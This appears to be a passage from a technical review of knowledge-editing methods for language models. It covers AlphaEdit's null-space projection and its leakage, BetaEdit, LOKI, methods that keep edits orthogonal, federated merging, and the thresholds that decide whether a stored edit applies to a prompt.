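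AlphaEdit also preserved the model's general abilities better than the other editors in the comparison. Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B on six language tasks, including sentiment classification and MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model scored about as well as it had before editing. With the other editors, its scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits.

Locality on CounterFact fell from about 89% to 69%. This is compatible with the proof that existing knowledge does not change, because the proof covers only the sampled keys and their combinations. An edit can still change the model's output for a neighbouring landmark whose key lies partly in the null space. Accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions, which are easier, held steady.

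Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce two scores for freely written text: fluency, which penalizes repetition, and consistency, which compares the text with a Wikipedia article about the new object. Their fluency scores were 8–15% lower than the published ones, and their consistency scores were lower by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. They found a likely fault in the code that generates text for batches of prompts. Replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to the published consistency scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherently.

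The cause is still unknown. On LLaMA-3-8B, fluency in the reproduction was 568.7 before editing and 569.5 after, so editing cannot explain the fluency gap. The low consistency scores that remained after the repair are more worrying, because reliability on these benchmarks does not measure whether a model can still write a sensible paragraph.

### Uneven results on newer models

Suresh and Hariharan also made 2,000 edits to each of five models that were not in the original paper. Reliability on CounterFact only compares the new object's probability with the old one's, so chance level is about 50%.

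| Model | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact locality, before and after | zsRE reliability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 84.0% → 80.0% | 40.9% → 96.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 87.1% → 66.5% | 32.7% → 92.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 91.7% | 85.1% → 60.0% | 29.9% → 88.0% |
| Phi3-3.8B | 48.9% | 54.5% → 49.7% | 2.2% → 0.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.3% | 86.1% → 55.2% | 10.9% → 0.4% |

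AlphaEdit worked on Qwen and Llama but failed on Phi3 and Gemma2. For Phi3, Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the model's combined weight matrices interfere with the method for locating a fact. They did not test this directly, and the matrix that AlphaEdit edits is still separate in Phi3. The benchmark may be part of the problem, since the unedited Phi3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probabilities, both below 0.02%, when completing "The capital of France is".

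Gemma2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before passing it on. Suresh and Hariharan argue that this breaks the mathematical assumptions of the null-space projection. The rescaling could cause errors in the target values, because their calculation assumes that the layer's output is added directly to the model's internal state. But it should not affect the protection of preserved keys, because rescaling an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

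Edits can also succeed in one language and fail in another. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to make English CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B. Reliability was 97.0% in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The keys for the same fact in English and Hindi overlap very little, so most of an English update has no effect when the question is asked in Hindi.

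### What happens after 5,000 edits

The original experiments stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan tested up to 10,000 on four models, and the table shows CounterFact reliability as the number of edits increased.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
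| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models were at chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up around this point. GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because another 5,000 edits would only fill the null space further. They leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The drop may also be a fault in the evaluation, since GPT-J's scores on the six language tasks declined only gradually.

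The evidence of lasting damage is stronger for LLaMA-3-8B, whose score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also ran three further benchmarks at intervals of 1,000 edits:

- BoolQ tests reading comprehension with yes-or-no questions. LLaMA-3-8B started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and finished below 0.1. Llama3.2-3B collapsed within the first few thousand edits, while GPT-J held up well.
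- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. LLaMA-3-8B declined gradually to the level of the two GPT models, which had scored poorly from the start.
- XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, and scores whether the model refuses the right ones. LLaMA-3-8B was stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply.

On XSTest, all four models finished with similar scores. They may have been responding similarly to every request, which would mean that LLaMA-3-8B could no longer tell safe requests from unsafe ones. An operator who checked only the edited facts would not notice this.

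### Why the guarantee leaks

The proof requires directions orthogonal to every preserved key, but with 100,000 keys of 14,336 entries each, there are usually none. Liu and colleagues point out in the BetaEdit paper that K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full-rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive and its true null space contains only the zero vector.

AlphaEdit gets around this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, while later papers give it as 0.02. The projector therefore keeps some directions in which the preserved keys have small components, so PK₀ is close to zero but not exactly zero.

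Liu and colleagues call the resulting error knowledge leakage and measure it as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ = WK₀ holds the original outputs for the preserved keys and Δ is the sum of all updates so far. The measure is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in those outputs, and it would stay at zero if the guarantee held.

The cut-off limits leakage only in proportion to the size of the total update, Δ. If every direction that P keeps has an eigenvalue below 0.02, the leakage is at most √0.02, or about 0.14, times the size of Δ, measured the same way. Long streams of edits therefore weaken the protection as the total update grows, and so do keys that lie mostly outside the null space, because they need larger updates.

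Liu and colleagues tracked the leakage over 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B. It grew steadily for AlphaEdit, with or without the term that protects earlier edits, and was often greater than MEMIT's. Judging by the formulas, this may be because MEMIT penalizes changes to a direction more heavily the more the preserved keys use it. AlphaEdit drops this weighting, so within its approximate null space it penalizes changes to a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009 no more than changes to one with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller.

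### BetaEdit restores the penalty

BetaEdit puts the missing term back. It still confines updates to the approximate null space, but it also penalizes whatever leaks out:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₁‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖²

The update becomes

RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)P)⁻¹

where λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty and λ₂, set to 10, keeps the calculation stable. In tests with 5,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, values of λ₁ up to 10 were too weak to prevent collapse. A value of 10,000 protected old knowledge but made new edits less reliable.

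For a stream of edits, BetaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits to the penalty and recomputes the projector P every 1,000 edits so that it also avoids those keys. Liu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that accounting for past edits keeps the total weight change smaller.

They tested the editors on streams of 10,000 edits, made one at a time instead of in batches of 100. They also scored the edits more strictly than the usual CounterFact test does, requiring the new object to be the model's most probable answer. All three editors in the table include protection for earlier edits. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality in percent.

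| Model and data | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, CounterFact | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 73.2 / 57.4 / 10.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, zsRE | 93.2 / 89.3 / 44.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 96.6 / 92.4 / 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 78.5 / 54.8 / 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, zsRE | 90.0 / 81.2 / 36.3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 92.1 / 84.0 / 37.0 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 27.2 / 15.5 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 40.3 / 3.9 | 86.0 / 41.8 / 4.1 |
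| GPT-J, zsRE | 0 / 0 / 0 | 88.3 / 83.1 / 22.8 | 92.5 / 86.5 / 24.7 |

Of BetaEdit, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, only BetaEdit never collapsed. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, MEMIT, which penalizes damage to old knowledge but doesn't use a projection, still had 87.1% reliability. AlphaEdit, which uses a projection without the penalty, had 0%. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, so neither mechanism is enough on every model.

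Removing one part of BetaEdit at a time leads to a similar conclusion. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-4B both collapsed without the leakage penalty, and also when BetaEdit kept the penalty but built its projector from K₀ alone. On GPT-J, all versions scored between 95.9% and 96.6%.

Editing still damages existing knowledge. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, BetaEdit's locality on LLaMA-3-8B was 10.2%, less than half the unedited model's 21.8%. On Qwen3-4B, locality fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. General abilities held up better, with LLaMA-3-8B scoring 57.4% on MMLU after the same edits.

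### LOKI takes its null space from the weights

AlphaEdit and BetaEdit both need a sample of existing knowledge. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the null space of the weight matrix W itself. In LLaMA-3-8B, W maps 14,336-dimensional inputs to 4,096-dimensional outputs, so at least 10,240 independent input directions have no effect on its output. This null space is exact, so no cut-off is necessary.

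The argument for using it depends on how training builds W. Each gradient descent step adds products of an error vector and an input key. If W started near zero, it is a sum of such products, and a direction orthogonal to every training key has no effect on W's output. Eskandar and colleagues use this to prove that the null space of the training keys lies inside the null space of W. They must also assume that the keys have changed little since the model processed them in training.

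Protecting old knowledge would require the reverse. LOKI writes into the null space of W, so old keys must have no component in that space, and the theorem does not guarantee this. For example, suppose W is the single row (1, −1) and an existing fact has the key (1, 1). The output for this key is 0, so the key lies in the null space of W even though the model uses it. An edit written along (1, 1) would change that output.

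Eskandar and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace they want is only part of the null space of W, and for zsRE they keep just the first 1,000 null-space directions. Every direction in the null space has a singular value of zero, so their order gives no reason to expect the first 1,000 to be the least used. There is some evidence that the approach is better than chance. In every layer they measured, the null space of W was closer to AlphaEdit's than a random subspace of the same size was, with a distance of 2.42 against 4.28 in one layer of Llama-3.

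LOKI also differs from AlphaEdit in how it chooses and trains layers. It chooses them separately for each edit, favouring those whose activations depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input. It then trains their weights by gradient descent, projecting every gradient onto the null space of W.

After 1,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI scored 0.91 for reliability, 0.87 for generalization and 0.88 for locality. AlphaEdit scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.65. Without the projection, LOKI's locality fell to 0.49, so the projection helps despite the gap in the theory. LOKI did less well on a set of descriptions of new people and things, where its locality on GPT-J after 75 edits was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for AlphaEdit.

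The saving in preparation time is smaller than the headline figure. Eskandar and colleagues estimate that collecting AlphaEdit's statistics for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B takes about 56 hours on an A100 processor, or 25 hours on an H200. But AlphaEdit edits only five of those layers, and by their timings, collecting the statistics for those five takes a little over two hours on the H200.

LOKI recomputes its projection from the current weights before each edit, so earlier edits affect how later ones can change the weights. But it doesn't store keys for those earlier edits and has no term that protects their answers.

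## Making edits orthogonal to one another

AlphaEdit's projector P does not stop edits with overlapping keys from interfering with one another, so several methods try to give each edit a direction that no other edit uses. How well this works depends on how much the keys of real facts overlap and how many separate directions a layer has.

### The interference law

Hu and colleagues worked out what a stream of ROME edits does to the layer's output at any key k. Let δᵢ be the residual of edit i, measured just before that edit is made. After n edits, the output at k has changed by

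p(k₁, k)·δ₁ + p(k₂, k)·δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k)·δₙ

where p(kᵢ, k) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

If k belongs to an existing fact, the whole sum is unwanted, but if it belongs to an edit, only the terms from later edits interfere, because the edit's residual already accounts for the earlier ones. The newest edit is therefore exact, and the oldest has the most interference.

The coefficient p(kᵢ, k) is the share of edit i's change that reaches k. It measures how much the two keys overlap after whitening, a rescaling that shrinks the directions ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides their first entries by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are perpendicular, so p is zero and ROME can edit either fact without affecting the other.

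### How much the keys of real facts overlap

Hu and colleagues measured p by comparing every pair of keys from 128 CounterFact facts in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. They found non-zero overlaps in every layer they examined. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of high ones. Within a model family, overlaps were weaker in larger models. They were also weaker in early layers than in late ones.

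The highest values of p were 1.00, in GPT-J's first layer, between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and between "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that these pairs are closely related knowledge in the model. A simpler explanation is that the subjects in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, before attention has added any context, so two subjects with the same last token have identical keys there. This would also explain why the next highest value was only 0.13. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the keys contain more context.

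Hu and colleagues conclude that these overlaps are the fundamental reason long streams of edits fail, and that interference grows linearly with the number of edits. The formula alone doesn't determine how fast interference grows, because the values of p average about zero and many terms could cancel unless the changes tend to point the same way.

*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten successive edits to a model that handles images and text. The edits were made with MEND, which uses an auxiliary network to predict the weight changes. Later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, mostly in similar directions. Ten edits by one editor are a small sample, but the pattern is more consistent with the changes building up than with them cancelling out.

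### Including past keys in each update

The most common remedy is to make every new update avoid the keys of earlier edits. A MEMIT-style update for edit t then becomes

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜ₋₁kₜ₋₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Here rₜ is the residual, K₀ contains the preserved keys, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. The inverse shrinks the update along any direction that earlier edits use. AlphaEdit has a similar term, and BetaEdit also removes the earlier keys from its projector.

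Including the past keys in each update protects past edits and also helps the model keep its general abilities. In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues explain the second effect with a theorem about the size of the total weight change. They assume that the edits are non-conflicting, meaning that for any two updates, multiplying matching entries and adding the products never gives a negative number. Under this assumption, the total change is smaller when each update includes the past keys than when it ignores them.

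The proof splits the squared size of a sum of updates into two parts. The first is the sum of the updates' squared sizes, and the second is twice the sum of the inner products of every pair. Including past keys makes each update less aligned with the earlier ones, which reduces the second part.

In the two-edit example, the landmarks have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If each edit needs a change of 10 and the term for old knowledge is negligible, the first update is (10, 0). It already changes the second landmark's output by 6, so the second edit has to supply only 4. If the second update is chosen without regard to the first key, it is (2.4, 3.2), and the squared size of the total is 100 + 16 + 48 = 164, where 48 is the pair term. An update orthogonal to the first key is (0, 5). It is larger by itself, but the pair term disappears and the squared size of the total is only 100 + 25 = 125.

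The assumption can fail even when the facts don't contradict each other. If the second landmark needs a change of only 5, the first edit overshoots by 1 and the second has to reverse the excess. The two plain updates then point in partly opposite directions. Their sum has size 9.4, compared with 10.1 when the second update is orthogonal to the first key.

As the theorem predicts, including past keys kept the total change smaller throughout 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B. As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced the past keys with keys from randomly chosen edits. This also limited the total change somewhat, but made the edits less successful. The benefit therefore depends on avoiding the directions of the past keys, not just on making smaller updates.

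Including past keys is much less effective when the keys overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking each key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so these keys are similar. The table gives reliability on LLaMA-3-8B.

| Key taken from | Past keys included | 300 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
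| Subject | No | 79.7% | 0% |
| Subject | Yes | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Last token of prompt | No | 26.3% | 0% |
| Last token of prompt | Yes | 54.7% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several edits about one subject cause the same problem. An edit to the Space Needle's location and another to its architect have nearly the same key, so the second can hardly avoid interfering with the first. The CounterFact and zsRE benchmarks mostly use a different subject for each edit, so they rarely expose this weakness.

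A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), derives upper limits on how fast the total change can grow. If updates are computed without past keys, each can add a similar amount, so the limit grows linearly with the number of edits. If past keys are included, the matrix being inverted grows with every edit and the t-th update shrinks roughly as 1/t, so the limit grows logarithmically, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Solving for all edits jointly gives a limit that doesn't grow with the number of edits.

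Past keys also add to the computation. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) estimates that a direct implementation needs work proportional to d³ for each edit, where d is the length of a key, plus work that increases with the number of stored keys. Its editor, RLSEdit, keeps the inverse matrix and adjusts it after each edit, so it only solves a small system the size of the new batch. It still stores a d × d matrix for each edited layer. In LLaMA-3-8B, where d is 14,336, this takes about 0.8 GB at four bytes per number.

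### Projecting away from earlier edits

A stricter approach is to forbid the directions of earlier edits instead of penalizing them. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, start from AlphaEdit's projector and shrink it after every batch:

P_new = P − QQᵀ

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the latest keys still inside the writable space. After the subtraction, no later update can use those directions. Lyu and colleagues prove that the new projector blocks every key written so far if Q keeps all the directions. In practice, EvoEdit discards directions below a threshold, so the protection is approximate.

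Blocking the first key's direction means the second update must be larger when the two keys are similar. If their cosine similarity is 0.98, the part of the second key orthogonal to the first has only about a fifth of the key's length. The second update then has to be about five times as large as usual to have the same effect, which also increases its effect on any unprotected key with a component in that orthogonal direction.

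GLIME, by Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applies the same principle to gradient descent. It keeps a matrix B whose columns span the directions of earlier updates, and removes them from each new gradient G:

G̃ = G(I − BBᵀ)

The gradient comes from three losses. One trains the model on the new fact, another retrains it on a few earlier edits, and the third trains it to prefer good answers to unrelated questions. After each training step, GLIME adds the main directions of G̃ to B. When B is full, GLIME drops the oldest directions, and later edits can use them again.

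Jung and colleagues give the capacity of B as 256 directions in one place and four in another. Even with 256, B would be full after about 21 edits, at four directions per step and three steps per edit, so it would cover only recent edits. The protection may also be weaker than the formula implies because the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's step separately and can turn an update back toward the blocked directions.

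Jung and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and let the model write its answers freely. The table shows the results of removing the projection, the repetition of earlier edits, or both, while keeping the preference loss.

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GLIME | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.379 |
| Without projection | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.385 |
| Without repetition | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.326 |
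| Without either | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.391 |

Repeating old edits accounts for most of their retention, because it trains them into the shared weights again. The projection mattered more on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, where the score fell from 0.633 to 0.412 without it.

Reducing the size of B to 32 lowered reliability to 0.614, well below the score with no projection, which is hard to explain. Jung and colleagues say that a small B represents past edits poorly, but weaker protection of those edits should still give reliability at least as high as no protection.

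### Removing what similar prompts share

The overlap between keys partly reflects wording. "The capital of Japan is" and "The capital of France is" concern different facts but share a template. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, tested whether this matters by building 200 statements of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", half in French and half in Chinese. For comparison, they translated 100 random zsRE facts into both languages. They then edited LLaMA-3-8B with MEMIT:

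| Edits | MEMIT's success rate |
|---|---|
| Random facts | 86% |
| Capitals, French | 71% |
| Capitals, Chinese | 64% |
| Capitals, both languages mixed | 56% |

AlphaEdit showed a similar drop. The groups' facts also came from different sources, so the template may not explain the whole difference.

Yu and colleagues' own method, ORE, leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small modules that adjust the activations at four layers. To find the adjustment for an edit, it runs the old statement and the new one through the model and takes the difference between their activations, Δ. It also collects activations from 2,000 unrelated statements with similar structures and finds their four main directions of variation, U. The part of Δ along those directions is then removed:

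Δ_orth = Δ − UUᵀΔ

Removing a common subspace from every edit makes each edit orthogonal to that subspace but not necessarily to the other edits. If the subspace is the first axis, the edits (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0) become (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are still not orthogonal.

What U represents is also somewhat uncertain. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding main directions, first subtracts the average activation. That average would contain whatever all the statements have in common, so U may mostly describe how they differ.

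ORE reached 92% on the capitals, but its orthogonality step seems to explain only part of its advantage. In a separate test with 1,000 zsRE edits, removing the loss that enforces orthogonality lowered reliability from 95.5% to 93.3% and generalization from 92.2% to 88.8%.

ORE protects unrelated facts less well than MEMIT on zsRE. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, its locality was 29.9%, compared with 32.1% for MEMIT. Yu and colleagues say this is because training encourages ORE's constraints but does not enforce them. All the edits also share the same modules, so an operator can switch them all off together but can't switch off just one.

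### How many orthogonal edits fit in a layer

A space with d dimensions holds at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of an edited layer have 6,400 entries, so no more than 6,400 edits can have fully separate directions. For LLaMA-3-8B, the limit is 14,336. Editing several layers doesn't raise these limits if each edit uses a direction in every edited layer, as in MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

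Preserved knowledge takes up some of this space. If it occupied 10,000 of LLaMA-3-8B's 14,336 directions, 4,336 would remain for edits. The actual number depends on the projector's cut-off.

A strict version of EvoEdit would use up one direction for each edit whose key was not already covered. Once no directions were left, P would be zero, and so would every further update. Old edits would be preserved, but the model couldn't learn new ones. Existing methods avoid this by ignoring small components or, like GLIME, by dropping the oldest directions.

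Letting keys overlap slightly makes room for many more of them, but small overlaps add up. If the keys point in random directions and the edits make unrelated changes of equal size, the combined interference at one key after n edits is about √(n/d) times the size of an edit, where d is the dimension of the keys. For LLaMA-3-8B, this ratio is 0.37 after 2,000 edits and 0.84 after 10,000. Real keys are less evenly spread, so edits computed independently would probably interfere more.

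### Isolation against exact subtraction

Correcting for earlier edits makes later ones depend on them. This dilemma follows from the update formulas, whatever the model.

The two-edit example showed that an operator can exactly subtract an update computed from the original weights, but that such updates interfere with one another when applied together.

If each update corrects for earlier ones, this disturbance shrinks or disappears. But subtracting an earlier update then leaves in place the corrections that later updates made for it, along with the directions chosen to avoid its key. The only exception is when the keys don't overlap, because then no correction was needed.

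Joint editing offers a way around this, using a formula from the follow-up by Liu and colleagues. They show that a sequential editor can match the joint solution at every step by keeping two running sums:

A = λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ) + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ

B = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₙkₙᵀ)

The edited weights are W₀ + BA⁻¹, where each edit adds one term to A and one to B, and each residual rᵢ is measured relative to the original weights W₀. An operator who has logged an edit's key and residual can therefore subtract that edit's two terms and solve again, which gives exactly the weights that the remaining edits would have produced. Liu and colleagues do not discuss removal, but it follows from their formula.

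The table compares the three approaches for the two landmarks. The first edit needs a change of 10 and the second a change of 5. Each cell gives the change at the first key, then at the second. The last column is the standard for exact removal.

| Method | Both edits present | First edit removed | Second edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update computed from W₀, removal by subtraction | 13 / 11 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
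| Second update avoids the first key, removal by subtraction | 10 / 5 | 0 / −1 | 3 / 5 |
| Running sums, removal by solving again | 10 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |

Only the running sums pass both tests, but they work only if the logged keys and residuals do not depend on other edits. This condition is hard to meet when an editor changes several layers, because editing a lower layer changes the keys that reach the layers above it.

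### Merging edits from several organizations

Sugawara and Okada (2026) faced the same dilemma in *FedAlphaEdit* while studying how organizations such as hospitals could edit a shared model without showing each other their edits. Each organization uses AlphaEdit on its own copy of the model, and a server combines the updates.

Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL evenly among ten participants. The table gives the share of successful edits and the score on neighborhood prompts for different ways of combining the updates.

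| Method | Edit success | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Add the updates | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Average the updates | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| Merging rule designed for MEMIT | 79.7% | 60.2% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% |
| All edits made in one place | 97.1% | 64.4% |

If the server added the updates together, it could easily withdraw a hospital's 500 edits by subtracting that hospital's exact update. But the updates interfere with each other so much that only about half the edits work. Averaging cuts each update to a tenth of its size, which protects neighbouring facts mainly because it makes the edits too weak.

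FedAlphaEdit asks each participant for one more matrix, PAᵢP, where Aᵢ is the sum of the products kkᵀ for that participant's keys. The server combines the updates as follows:

Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + βI)]·(Σ PAᵢP + βI)⁻¹

Each participant's update contains an inverse that accounts for that participant's edits. Multiplying by PAᵢP + βI cancels that inverse, and the last factor replaces it with one that accounts for all participants' edits. Sugawara and Okada prove that the result equals a single AlphaEdit update for the pooled edits if all participants compute their keys on the same model and solve for their edits only once.

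The server's formula has the same structure as the running sums, so the server can remove a participant's edits in the same way, by leaving that participant out of both sums and solving again. If it had a separate record for each edit, it could remove edits one at a time. Sugawara and Okada did not test removal, and the matrices are large, at 164 MB per participant for each edited layer of GPT-2 XL.

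Their tests show how much editing several layers weakens the guarantee. With five edited layers, the merged update differed from the centrally computed one by an average of 45% of the latter's size, and edit success was 2.4 percentage points lower. When they edited only one layer, the difference fell to 1.8% and edit success matched to within 0.1 points. Removing edits by solving again would probably cause a similar error in a model with several edited layers, because the remaining keys would still reflect the deleted edits.

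## Deciding whether a stored edit applies to a prompt

An edit stored in a codebook, adapter or side memory has no effect until the editor selects it. The editor can get this scope decision wrong by missing a prompt that an edit should cover, activating an edit when none applies, or picking the wrong edit.

Singh saw a likely case of this with WISE. A standard toolkit scored 141 of 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J as successful, but when the model generated its answers, only 98 contained the new object. Singh attributes the gap to WISE's switch between the original matrix and its copy, a switch that also has to work during generation. The two checks scored answers differently, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

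### Choosing an edit is harder than using it

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If an edit changes the answer to "Who is the UK's prime minister?" to Boris Johnson, its scope includes rewordings of that question as well as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"

SERAC stores its edits as text. A small classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model generates the answer from the prompt and that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

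This division let Mitchell and colleagues score the two steps separately. On difficult questions inside an edit's scope, such as true-or-false versions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the second model 98.7%. In a fact-checking task, the classifier rejected 99.3% of randomly chosen claims but only 70.6% of claims that closely resembled the edit.

### Why one distance threshold is not enough

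Most later editors replace the trained classifier with a distance or similarity threshold, such as GRACE's radii. This works only if rewordings of an edited prompt are closer to its key than unrelated prompts are.

Rizwan and colleagues give an example where they are not. The edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". A model's hidden states can place "The twin city of Portsmouth is" closer to it than the true paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Suppose the distances are 3 for Portsmouth and 5 for the paraphrase:

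| Threshold | Paraphrase, at distance 5 | Portsmouth prompt, at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Missed | Correctly left alone |
| 4 | Missed | Wrongly given the edit |
| 6 | Correctly given the edit | Wrongly given the edit |

A low threshold misses the paraphrase and a high one activates the edit for Portsmouth. No threshold gets both prompts right.

Rizwan and colleagues call this lexical bias: shared wording affects the distance more than shared meaning does. To measure it, they paired each of 500 CounterFact edits with a paraphrase and an unrelated prompt that used similar words. In the second layer, the unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was for 46% of edits in T5-small, 11% in Llama-2-7b and 10% in GPT2-XL. They chose that layer because the bias was weak there and generally stronger in the middle layers.

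These percentages understate how hard it is to set one threshold for all edits, because they compare each paraphrase only with an unrelated prompt for the same edit. A shared threshold has to be larger than the distance from any edit to its farthest paraphrase and smaller than the distance from any edit to its closest unrelated prompt.

### A projector that separates similar wording

PENME, the editor by Rizwan and colleagues, passes the hidden state through a small two-layer network, the projector, before comparing it with the stored keys. Contrastive training teaches the projector which prompts belong together. If d is the distance between two projected prompts, the loss for a pair is

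½d² if the prompts should match, and ½·max(0, m − d)² if they should not.

The first expression pulls an edit and its paraphrases together. The second pushes an edit away from unrelated prompts, and from other edits with similar wording, until they are at least a margin m apart.

PENME then gives each edit its own threshold, equal to the distance to its farthest training paraphrase plus a small allowance τ for wordings the projector was not trained on. When a prompt falls within the threshold of its nearest key, the method returns the stored answer as text and the model stops computing.

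The projector removed most of the bias. On held-out prompts, the share of edits for which an unrelated prompt was closer than the paraphrase fell from 46% to 6.4% in T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% in GPT2-XL and from 11% to zero in Llama-2-7b. The table shows how this affected editing in GPT2-XL, with 2,000 edits on CounterFact and 1,000 on zsRE. Each cell gives generalization, then locality.

| Editor | CounterFact | zsRE |
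|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.003 / 0.996 | 0.010 / 1.000 |
| MELO | 0.020 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.004 |
| PENME | 0.875 / 0.847 | 0.940 / 0.957 |
| PENME, projector trained on other facts | 0.768 / 0.850 | 0.768 / 0.733 |

MELO missed nearly every paraphrase on CounterFact and activated on nearly every unrelated prompt on zsRE. PENME did well on both paraphrases and unrelated prompts, but it had an advantage in the main test because its projector had trained on other paraphrases of the same edits and on unrelated prompts chosen for them.

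The last row is closer to real use because Rizwan and colleagues trained the projector on 2,000 other CounterFact facts, then kept it fixed while adding edits one at a time. The scores fell most on zsRE, whose questions differ in style from the training prompts.

A fixed projector also keeps the edits more separate. If the projector is trained on all the edits together, each key depends partly on the other edits. Deleting one entry then leaves keys that differ from those produced by training on the remaining edits alone.

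### The errors that remain

Even with the projector, no single distance threshold separates all paraphrases from all unrelated prompts. In Llama-2-7b, the average distance from an edit was 0.25 for held-out paraphrases and 1.38 for unrelated prompts, but the farthest paraphrase was 1.59 away and the closest unrelated prompt was 0.62 away.

Giving each edit its own threshold helps, but it also causes errors. An edit with one distant training paraphrase gets a large threshold, so it can apply to unrelated prompts. Raising τ improves generalization but lowers locality, as with any other distance threshold.

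Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the remaining false activations are caused by uneven thresholds and no longer by shared wording. But their figures suggest that wording still contributes. In GPT2-XL, a word-overlap score between a prompt and its nearest edit averaged about 0.26 for false activations and about 0.10 for prompts that PENME correctly left alone.

### Adding a second check

*HoReN* also treats the poor generalization of stored edits as a routing problem, but it adjusts the prompt's vector instead of training a projector. It scales all vectors to length 1, so only their directions matter. It then moves the prompt's vector part of the way toward the keys it most resembles before applying the threshold.

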